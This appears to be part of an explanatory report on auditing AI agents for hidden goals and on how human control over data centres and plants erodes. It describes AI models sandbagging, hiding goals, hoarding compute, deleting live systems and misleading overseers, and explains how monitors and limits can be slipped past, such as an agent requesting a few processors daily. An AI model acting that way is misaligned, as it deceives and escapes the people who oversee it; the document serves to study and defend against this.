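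Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes a model's internal activity through the same layers several times so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning traces than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until no human could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

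For the engineer, this decline matters mainly when a trace looks innocent. If the chance of catching a hidden goal in a trace fell from 90% to 50%, the probability of a hidden goal after an innocent-looking trace would be 23% instead of 6%. A trace that sets out a plan to hide copies from the company would still be strong evidence of a hidden goal, because an agent doing a routine backup has no reason to write one.

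### Looking inside the model

Evidence from a model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model writes. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for reading some of this activity, called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*). This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words.

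Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain. In that theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing stays inaccessible. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, locate the discovery in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary isn't fully independent, because it drew on several discussions with one of the researchers while the work was still changing.

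The lens might reveal a plan that a model holds in this workspace but leaves out of its trace. If the engineer saw the concept of shutdown become active whenever the agent copied files, that would be a good reason to investigate. It wouldn't establish a purpose, though, because the same concept might be active in an agent that backs up files in case a server fails. A trained habit might not appear at all, because it could operate entirely in processing that the model can't put into words.

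Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers then try to match to recognisable ideas. In the model trained to deny its goal, Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model exploited several quite different biases, such as recommending films and writing needless decimals. It was also active when the model read the documents that had taught it about the biases. An auditor wants this kind of link because it connects scattered habits to a single source. But the feature also responds to chemistry and to technical writing in general. The researchers already knew the goal when they found the feature, and they don't know whether it would have helped someone who didn't.

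### Audits for planted goals

Blind audits address that last problem. One group trains a model to have a secret, and another group tries to discover it. In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this, then had four teams investigate it. Three of the teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench*. This shows that such audits can work, but four teams and one model are far too few to establish a success rate. If each team had the same chance of success, that chance could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

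A later audit went much worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging, or performing worse on tests than they could. The opposing team had given the other three odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the auditors caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models. Only one of the four accused models was sandbagging, compared with two of the original five, so an accusation was weak evidence that a model was innocent.

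The auditors then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example of a test question was enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one the auditors had missed. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the final score was two out of five, the same as calling every model a sandbagger. This method may be more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, since a developer can apply the training to every model without first deciding which ones are sandbagging.

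*AuditBench* replaced human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat the audit many times. The agent investigated 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. Both figures are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

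The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned it from examples and then received stronger training in concealment. Tools for reading internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training.

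Some of these failures came from the investigator, not the tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked up features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The investigating agent saw this evidence but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding, and never came up with the right hypothesis. The engineer could easily make the same mistake with the stored copies if she had not considered that an agent might keep them for itself.

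### From planted goals to natural ones

Researchers can measure how often an audit finds a planted goal because they know what the goal is. When a goal arises by accident in training, nobody has a known answer to check the audit against. If an audit of such a model finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goal, or the audit may have missed one.

This affects the engineer's estimate, which stood at 37.5% after she found the copies. Suppose an audit of the model finds no hidden goal, and such audits never report a goal that isn't there. If they detect natural goals as often as *AuditBench*'s best tool detected planted behaviours, her estimate falls to 20%. If they detect them at the average rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 32%. If they never detect natural goals, it stays at 37.5%. She can't determine which figure to use from the experiments with planted goals.

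Natural goals are probably harder to find than planted ones. *AuditBench* notes that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a goal that developed over long training may be spread much more widely. An auditor of a planted model also knows that there is something to find and roughly how specific it is. A natural tendency might not fit into a sentence that an auditor could guess. None of the 14 planted behaviours involves gathering compute or money. Most are habits of conversation, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, so even a perfect score would be indirect evidence about finding long-term goals that involve resources.

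A natural goal might, however, be easier to detect than a planted one. Developers don't normally train a model to deny its goals, so a natural goal might come out under simple questioning, as the planted one did before its concealment training. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging directly into their models, which left no reasoning for auditors to read. They point out that a model that worked out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its trace might contain that reasoning. It might also be harder to catch, if it could adapt to what the auditors were doing.

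Researchers could narrow the gap by auditing a model whose natural misconduct is already well documented. The research model behind most of the July 2026 attack would be a good candidate. Auditors who had not heard about the attack could examine the model and predict what it would do if it had an impossible task and a way to contact other agents. Researchers would need to compare these predictions with predictions for a similar model that had behaved well, because auditors who expect the worst of every model will sometimes be right. One test wouldn't produce a reliable detection rate, but it would provide direct evidence about how well auditors can detect a tendency that nobody planted.

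## What control over infrastructure consists of and how it erodes

An engineer can switch off an agent without knowing its goals. If an audit leaves her unsure whether the agent on the cluster has a hidden goal, she can still cancel its job, delete what it stored and give the work to somebody else. Her uncertainty matters much more if she can no longer do those things, or if they would cost so much that her company won't allow them.

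### What the definitions count as lost

In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The wording in the 2025 edition was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case would count if people could regain control at great expense. The 2026 definition includes such cases.

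Bengio and colleagues focus on what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control over them. They largely set aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their control weakens.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), defines loss of control as an AI system departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent or contain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. By this definition, a cloud customer who couldn't stop a runaway agent would have lost control even if the cloud provider could cut the power. Bengio and colleagues' definition wouldn't cover that case, because the provider would still be in control.

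The think tank's report also defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs such as deception or unauthorised resource acquisition appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in ordinary use. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale measures how AI systems behave but not how much people depend on them, so a company could dismiss everyone able to run its plant by hand and would still be at level 0 as long as its AI system behaved well.

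Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate a cost for, and divided loss of control into three grades of severity. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in losses. This figure is adjusted for inflation from the $1 billion at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

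Their chart has separate axes for severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both. The chart therefore can't show a loss that starts small but is very hard to undo, which is what a slow handover of control would probably look like. They also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method.

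*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what people can still do rather than what AI systems might do to them. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that wouldn't come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals don't conflict too much with the main goal. People must also be able to change their goals.

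On this account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for example when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is at issue and at what level. A factory's owners might gain control over costs while its maintenance crew loses control over the machines. The definition is too broad to identify which losses are due to AI, because a recession or a flood can also take away people's ability to achieve their goals.

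Whether loss of control has already happened depends on how it is defined. Stix and colleagues show this with a coding agent that wiped a company's live database after being told to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for AI models refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers that case. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition doesn't cover it, because the company could easily regain control.

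### Four abilities

The definitions are easier to apply to a real building as four testable abilities. People need to be able to see what a system is doing, stop it, reverse its effects, and replace it, which means getting the work done without it. None of the four works uses exactly this list, but each ability comes from at least one of them. Seeing corresponds to Chin and colleagues' sensing. Stopping and reversing come from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition, in which the operator must be able to contain bad outcomes and restore a safe state. Replacing comes from Chin and colleagues' concern with what people can't do for themselves.

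| Ability | In a data centre | In an automated plant |
|---|---|---|
| See | Meters, job records and logs show what is running, though not always why | Sensors show temperatures, flows and output, but a faulty sensor can hide a problem |
| Stop | Staff can cancel a job or cut the power within minutes | An emergency stop works at once, but halting some processes suddenly is dangerous or ruins equipment |
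| Reverse | Staff can restore files from backups, but can't recall data or money that has left | Operators can restore old settings, but can't recover spoiled batches or repair damage quickly |
| Replace | Other machines or programs can do the work, if somebody knows how to set them up | People can run the plant by hand, if they have the training and the equipment allows it |

Operators' strongest form of control over a data centre is the ability to stop it. They can also readily reverse events inside it, but not those outside. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but nothing could undo the copying of its private code. An industrial plant is harder to stop. If an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, metal can solidify in its cells, so its operators need a safe stopping point as well as an off switch.

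The abilities also support one another. People have no reason to stop a system if they can't see the problem, and they lose more by stopping it if they can't replace it.

### The cost of stopping

Suppose a company runs an automated plant and gets a warning that its AI system may be about to cause serious harm. If stopping the system would prevent all of the harm, then stopping is worthwhile when

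p × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size and C is the cost of stopping. The figures that follow are invented. The possible harm is $500 million, and the plant loses $2 million for each day it stands idle. A trained crew can take over by hand in half a day, so stopping costs $1 million. The company should stop the system if the chance of harm is above 0.2%.

A few years later the crew is gone, the suppliers send their orders straight to the AI system, and getting the plant running without it would take 20 days. Stopping would now cost $40 million, and the threshold has risen to 8%.

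The company still owns the plant, the off-switch still works, and no AI system has seized anything or resisted anyone. But the company would once have stopped the system after a warning of a 5% chance of harm, because stopping cost only $1 million. Stopping now would cost more than the $25 million expected loss from carrying on, so the company should carry on. Given these costs, a review of the manager's decision to ignore the warning would find no mistake. If there was a mistake, it was made earlier, through many small decisions to save money.

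Dependence also means the company needs much stronger evidence before it acts. If the chance of harm starts at 0.1%, a warning that is twice as likely when harm is coming as when it isn't would be enough to reach the old threshold. To reach the new threshold of 8%, the warning would have to be about 87 times as likely. A check that caught 58% of cases, the rate at which the best tool in *AuditBench* found planted behaviours, would meet that standard only if it raised a false alarm in fewer than one in 150 harmless cases. If stopping would prevent only half of the harm because the damage had already begun, the threshold would double to 16%.

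Keeping the crew would save the company $24 million each time it got such a 5% warning. If the crew costs $3 million a year, it pays for itself as long as these warnings come more than once every eight years. But in a typical year there would be no warning, and a manager under pressure to cut that year's costs would see only an idle crew.

Dependence can still be worthwhile. If the AI system saves the company $50 million a year, the company may reasonably accept that stopping it would be expensive, just as factories gave up their own steam engines for power from the grid. Erosion of control is a problem mainly when nobody has worked out what could be lost, or when the losses will fall on other people.

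### Losing the skill to take over

The crew that runs a piece of infrastructure might lose its usefulness even if no one dismisses it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained that designers of industrial processes automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and people are poor at watching for rare events. An operator who is out of practice must then take over in the situations the designers couldn't handle, which require more skill than routine work.

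Bainbridge also noticed that early automated plants relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, experience that later operators wouldn't have. A plant could therefore pass every test of its manual fallback for ten years and fail soon after its older staff retired. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, having them practise on simulators. Both cost money, and manual running usually lowers output a little, so managers of a busy plant have a reason to skip it.

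Something similar may be happening in office work. Bengio and colleagues report several studies in which, within the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell among early-career workers but held steady or rose among older ones. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI use or exposure and total employment. These results are compatible, but the decline among early-career workers matters more for control, because in fifteen years today's juniors are the people who would know how to do the work without AI. However, the studies measured employment rather than skill, and a junior who learns to check an AI system's work closely may end up knowing more than one who spent those years on routine tasks.

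### A scenario in a defence ministry

Bollinger and colleagues describe how the abilities might fail together in a large organisation. In their hypothetical case of "institutional compromise", a defence ministry hires a company to supply an AI system that manages military logistics. Political pressure speeds up deployment and limits testing. The system has legitimate access to stock records, purchasing, transport and budgets, and it is judged on efficiency.

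The AI system begins to reroute supplies based on its own assessment of threats and to buy things its commanders didn't intend. When officials ask questions, its answers satisfy them but hide how much it is deciding by itself. Over six months, the ministry's suppliers and procedures adapt to its decisions, and overriding them would now disrupt operations. When fighting breaks out, forward positions turn out to be short of supplies, and the ministry can't undo these changes quickly enough to help them.

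The ministry keeps its legal authority over the system throughout, but it stops seeing what the system does because the explanations it receives sound reasonable. The changes around the system then make it harder to replace, and so harder to stop. All of this can happen even if the system doesn't seek power, as long as its measure of success omits something important.

The least convincing part of the scenario is that the shortage stays hidden for six months, until the fighting. Armies count their stocks, and officers at forward positions complain when deliveries don't come. The ministry would have to rely on the AI system's own figures and have no other way to receive complaints. That is possible, but a monthly count by people who don't report through the system would probably expose the shortage. The scenario gives more reason to keep such counts than to expect this outcome.

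### The AWS outage

Bollinger and colleagues call the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a small-scale version of this pattern. Amazon disputes that AI was to blame.

The Financial Times based its account on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. AWS normally required a second person to approve such changes, but did not in this case. The company treated the tool as an extension of the engineer using it, with the same permissions. Employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

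Amazon attributed the December outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon said the earlier incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

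The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do, and Amazon describes what allowed the agent to do it. In its published statements, Amazon rejects the blame placed on AI but doesn't claim that Kiro did something else.

Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder thinks this is hard to reconcile with an explanation based on user error, but the rule fits either account, because a second reviewer is also a sensible remedy for a person with too many permissions. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that the new measures also included extra training for staff in using AI tools. This is more telling, because it suggests that Amazon saw at least part of the problem in how staff used those tools.

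Whether it was a coincidence depends on how often agents and people make destructive changes when they have the same permissions. Amazon said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the reports give no rates for agents or people, and two outages are too few to show a difference.

The outage was almost certainly a deviation by Stix and colleagues' grades, since it was hard to miss and AWS restored the service, though this took 13 hours. That makes it a poor example of institutional compromise, which is slow and hidden. But it shows that a stored permission can take away a person's chance to stop an agent before it acts. The outage also interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, so some of Amazon's customers in China temporarily lost one of their ways to track their spending and use of AWS.

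### Delegation in computing

An unnoticed bill at the same company fits the slow pattern better. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on having Anthropic's Claude do coding tasks, and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. The spending came to about $12,000 a day, roughly what the daily AI use of five median OpenAI researchers would cost at customer prices. Control failed because nobody saw the spending. Amazon owned the account and could presumably have ended the spending easily on any of those days. The sum is very small for a company of Amazon's size, which may be why it went unnoticed for so long.

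Some companies push their staff to delegate more. Jacobs reports that Amazon set a goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Such a target rewards delegation whether or not it helps, and an engineer trying to meet it has little reason to keep doing by hand what an agent could do.

Companies also use AI to oversee AI. In a statement of research priorities agreed by scientists and companies in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that leading developers increasingly do this, including in safety tests. They warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. At Anthropic, for example, people see only a tiny share of the transcripts that its automated monitors flag.

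Anthropic has no less control with the monitors than it would without them, because people could never have read a billion actions a month and most of them would otherwise have gone unchecked. But whether the company notices problems now depends on the monitors being right. It can test this by having people review a random sample of the actions that the monitors passed. If reviewers found no problems in 3,000 such actions, they could be about 95% confident that the monitors were missing problems in fewer than one action in 1,000. With a billion actions a month, there could still be up to a million missed problems, so a clean sample is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones.

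In computing, it is unusually easy to reverse changes and replace systems after an agent makes a serious mistake. Programmers keep old versions of their code, operators keep backups, and a company can move much of its work to rented machines within hours. Evidence from software companies therefore probably understates how much control people would lose by delegating the same amount elsewhere.

### Power grids and industrial plant

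There is much less evidence about AI agents in physical industry. Bengio and colleagues list energy grids among the critical environments where an AI system's access and permissions could make a loss of control more severe. But the American figures they cite for AI use by sector range from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, with utilities and manufacturing presumably in between.

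Even those percentages are a poor measure of control, because they count any use of AI, whether or not it involves delegation. A power company where an engineer drafts reports with a chatbot counts as using AI, as does one that lets an agent set the output of its generators, but only the second has handed over any control of the grid.

Power grids depended on automation long before AI agents existed. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, faster than any person could. But engineers can inspect the rules that relays follow and test each one separately. This is harder to do with an AI agent that assesses a situation and chooses what to do.

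Two older grid failures show why these abilities matter. In August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and its control-room staff didn't realise for more than an hour. They still had the switches they needed but didn't know there was a reason to use them. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by taking over the computers that controlled the grid. Crews replaced the computers with manual work, going to substations to operate the equipment by hand, and restored power within hours.

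Neither case involved an AI agent, so they are evidence about dependence on automation in general. But they suggest what to look for in a utility or factory that has begun to delegate work to an AI system. The most direct measure is how long the site takes to switch to running without the system, and how much the switch costs. If switching took half a day one year and three days the next, control has eroded, even if the system has performed perfectly.

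Staffing records could show how many people on each shift have run the process by hand in the past year, and how many of them are close to retirement. The rate at which operators override the AI system is harder to interpret, because a falling rate could mean either that the system has improved or that operators have stopped checking its recommendations. To tell these apart, a plant could occasionally insert a bad recommendation in a simulator and see whether anyone rejects it.

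### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Erosion at one plant is a problem for its owner and neighbours. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that a similar process could weaken people's influence over whole societies. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, incentives could lead the economy, culture and states each to lose their alignment with human preferences. The argument has roughly five steps:

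1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes able to supply most of what people contribute, at lower cost.
3. Competition leads companies and states to use AI in people's place, even where many of those involved would prefer not to.
4. As institutions need people less, they respond less to what people want.
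5. The systems influence one another, so people can't easily use one of them to correct the rest.

People could lose the ability to direct resources or influence outcomes even if no AI system ever sought power. For example, voters might be unable to get their government to slow down automation if most of its revenue comes from automated companies.

Economists disagree about the second step. According to Bengio and colleagues, much of the dispute over AI's effect on jobs comes from disagreement about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. If a large share of work still needs people, they keep much of their bargaining power, and the rest of the argument is far weaker.

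The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer the Soviet Union as a case of people losing control of something they had made. Citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party, whose leaders came to maintain the system mainly for its own sake. Yet the Soviet state depended on its workers and soldiers throughout, and this didn't make it responsive to them. Norway's government gets a great deal of money from oil and gas, which need relatively few workers, and it has remained democratic. A government's need for its people is therefore neither enough to keep it responsive nor strictly necessary. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. Kulveit and co-authors' argument is more convincing as a description of a pressure that institutions could resist than as a prediction that they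 will fail.

Present conduct supports the third step most strongly. Bengio and colleagues list economic incentives, strategic pressure and the expectation that early adopters will gain a lasting advantage as forces behind decisions to deploy AI. They add that competition may lead companies to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Amazon's target for AI use is a mild example, though it shows only what managers want and not whether competition left them no choice.

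### Reasons to doubt that control will erode

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI because companies that deploy systems they can't control will suffer errors, lawsuits and lost customers. Regulators add to this commercial pressure, especially where lives are at stake. Events partly support this view. AWS tightened its rules after the outage, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that doubts about agents' reliability and security are slowing their adoption.

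But a company has an incentive to prevent only the losses it expects to bear. In the plant example, suppose that $400 million of the $500 million in harm would fall on neighbours and customers who could never recover it. The company would then weigh the cost of stopping against only $100 million. Its threshold would be 1% before it became dependent and 40% afterward. If it counted everyone's losses, the later threshold would be 8%. Liability rules can close much of this gap if courts can establish what happened and the company can afford to pay. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so commercial interest evidently wasn't enough in those cases. They call for stronger incentives to use these methods.

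Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, only as fast as organisations change their habits and rules, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The low figures for construction and agriculture fit this view, and Bengio and colleagues likewise mention institutional frictions, difficulty connecting AI to existing systems, and cost as obstacles. But they also report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by the middle of 2025, up from 30% the previous December. Individual use can evidently grow very quickly, though AI systems probably won't get permission to run power stations at that speed.

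Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden collapse of human control over industry, but weaker evidence against erosion, which can happen slowly. A plant that loses one experienced operator a year will eventually have none, though no single year will look alarming. Slow adoption does give owners and regulators time to measure the loss and pay for a fallback, if they choose to use it.

A further reason for doubt is that people have never fully understood the complex systems they rely on. Nobody knows everything about how a continental power grid or a global supply chain works, and doctors prescribe some medicines without knowing exactly how they act. These examples are a good argument against the idea that control requires complete understanding, since a doctor who can watch a patient's response and withdraw the drug has a good deal of control. Chin and colleagues partly agree, since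 they hold that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has long existed.

The comparison with AI is only partly reassuring, because older systems have some features that AI systems may lack. Engineers can usually divide a grid into parts, each of which somebody understands, but they can't yet do this with a large AI model. AI models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them, which an electrical transformer doesn't do. Older systems also had staff who could improvise when something unexpected happened, as the Ukrainian crews did at their substations. A utility that hands more operations to AI agents could check whether it still has such staff by scheduling shifts without the agents when demand is low and recording what goes wrong.

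## What monitoring can detect

A utility's fallback helps only if somebody notices that it is needed. In 2003, the staff in the Ohio control room had working switches but no working alarm. To raise an alarm about an AI agent, an observer needs some idea of how much of a resource the agent is using, whose account or machine it is using, or why. The amount is usually the easiest to find out and the purpose the hardest.

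| Observer | How much | Whose | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the organisation running the agent) | Yes, job by job | The account, though not always whether a person or an agent was using it | Often, if it keeps the instructions and the agent's records |
| Cloud provider | Yes, customer by customer | The paying customer | At most the broad type of computation |
| Power supplier | The total for a site | The holder of the electricity account | No |
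| Payment firm | Money spent, not computing done | Payer and payee | Roughly what the money bought |
| Outside researcher | Estimates for large sites | Sometimes, from public records | Sometimes, if a user publishes a transcript |
| Public authority | Whatever it can legally demand | The same | The same, provided somebody recorded it |

### The operator

The operator set the task, so it has the best chance of learning what resources are being used for. But it can easily miss an agent that never breaks a rule. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, calls such an agent a "synthetic insider threat". The agent can gather data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted, and it has no social life in which colleagues might notice something odd. This argument is based on how permissions work and does not report an actual case.

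Suppose the engineer's cluster blocks any request for more than ten processors at once. An agent that asks for two more every day and never releases any will hold 56 after four weeks without triggering the rule. A limit on the total wouldn't stop it either, because the researcher's allowance is 200. The engineer would have to know what the task is and compare the total with what it needs.

Similarly, the experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed consistently recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires, or that apply the sophistication of a government hacking team to a trivial aim. They had less faith in timing, since an agent can easily imitate human working hours and plenty of ordinary software runs all night. Excess is also an imperfect sign. The agent in the App Store trial greatly reduced the bill by reorganising its work, which nobody had asked it to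 do.

### The cloud provider

A cloud provider can compare thousands of customers, so it might notice a pattern that no single customer could. But unauthorised jobs are probably rare, so even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a provider runs a million jobs a day, ten of them unauthorised, and its detector catches 95% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it would get 9.5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. If each alarm took fifteen minutes to check, the provider would need more than thirty people checking alarms full-time.

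Catching all ten offending jobs would barely raise the share of alarms that are genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the provider would have to reduce false flags to about one in 105,000 legitimate jobs. If it ran a second detector on the flagged jobs, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, about nine true alarms and one false one would remain. But an unusual legitimate job that triggers one detector will often trigger another. If the second detector repeated a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 100 would remain.

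The provider has an easier task if one agent started all ten unauthorised jobs, because catching any one of them might be enough to find the agent. A detector that caught only 30% of such jobs would still catch at least one of the ten about 97% of the time, assuming each detection is independent of the others. The provider could therefore accept a less sensitive detector to get far fewer false alarms.

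The number of false alarms also depends on how many jobs the cluster runs. At a thousand jobs a day, the original detector would raise about one false alarm daily, which the engineer could check in a morning.

### The power supplier

A thousand AI chips drawing about 1.4 kilowatts each use about 1.4 megawatts, or roughly 0.15% of the capacity of a 946-megawatt site, which is close to the largest in 2026. If the site's demand normally varies by 1%, the extra chips add about a seventh of an ordinary fluctuation, and the electricity supplier would not detect them from its readings.

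If the fluctuations were random and the supplier knew the normal level, averaging a few hundred independent readings might be enough. But demand also shifts as large jobs start and finish, and as the weather changes how much cooling the site needs, so there is no steady level to compare with.

Meters inside the building are more useful. At 72 chips to a rack, a thousand chips fill about 14 racks, and the site's operator would almost certainly notice 14 idle racks going to full power. At a busy site, however, the operator expects the racks to be in full use. Diversion is even harder to detect this way, because chips that switch from one heavy job to another may draw about the same power. In the ROME case, a firewall raised the alarm.

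Power readings are better at exposing a large undeclared facility than a small job inside a declared one, because an unexplained 100-megawatt grid connection is hard to hide from the electricity supplier.

### The payment firm

A bank or card company knows who paid whom, when and how much. It could notice that a small firm's payments to a cloud provider had tripled in a week, but it couldn't tell whether the extra computing was for unauthorised work or a successful product launch. Banks generally have to check their customers' identities, so they may know better than the cloud provider who is behind an account.

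Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for billing anomalies and unusual purchases of compute. They add that agents' payments are hard to distinguish from other automated payments, and that little research exists on what agents can do with money. An agent may also not need to pay for compute, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Payment records would be most informative about an agent that had left its owner's machines and had to rent others.

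### What outsiders can look for

Bollinger and colleagues published their study in June 2026, a few weeks before the breach. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 14 experts in fields including AI security, cybersecurity, human rights investigations and the tracking of weapons programmes. The interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. This probably made the experts more candid, but it also means readers can't check which expert supports which judgement.

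The study ranks 12 observable traces by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post online; output out of proportion to the task | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models; plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies on other machines | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
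| Purchasing and budget records; public code and leaked keys; incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security; statistical fingerprints of agents' infrastructure; odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Non-stop activity or activity too fast for a person | Medium | Low |

The experts had most confidence in watching traffic to model providers, which Bollinger and colleagues call the most reliable structural detection point currently available. A highly capable agent needs a highly capable model to reason with, and only a few companies run such models for customers, so the agent has to contact one of them for each step of its reasoning. A machine that contacts a model provider thousands of times a day without a legitimate reason would stand out. This traffic is also becoming more important to agents because developers are getting more of their models' abilities from computation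 during use, as opposed to training.

An agent that runs a downloaded model on the machine it occupies would produce no such traffic. It is also unclear how an outsider could observe the traffic that other agents produce. Bollinger and colleagues say that this monitoring needs no privileged access, but they also say that the relevant traces are visible to cloud companies and model providers, and they compare the method to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. An outside researcher can look up who registered an internet address but can't normally watch a stranger's connections. The method therefore suits network owners and model providers much better than the independent groups the study hopes to equip. Even network owners and model providers would learn only that something was using a model and how much, not the purpose of that use.

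Bollinger and colleagues describe their frameworks as exploratory and say nobody has validated them against real incidents, because none had been confirmed. The rankings are expert judgements, not measured detection rates. Without a false-alarm rate for any of the traces, nobody can repeat the calculation for the cloud provider's detector to find out whether a trace rated "high" would be usable.

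The July breach is a partial test. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn how a test was scored, which is the kind of disproportion the experts had recommended looking for. Monitoring traffic to model providers would have revealed much less, because the agents' reasoning ran on OpenAI's own systems, where OpenAI expected it to run.

*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI companies locked their systems down quickly after that summer's breakouts, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. OpenAI's experience only partly fits this, because its monitoring had flagged suspicious activity in June, but the company failed to recognise how serious it was.

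### Counting incidents in public posts

Transcripts that users post online are the only trace in the study's top category that anyone has collected on a large scale. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for signs of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users intend. It gathered about 3.4 million posts from X (formerly Twitter) that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misconduct or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

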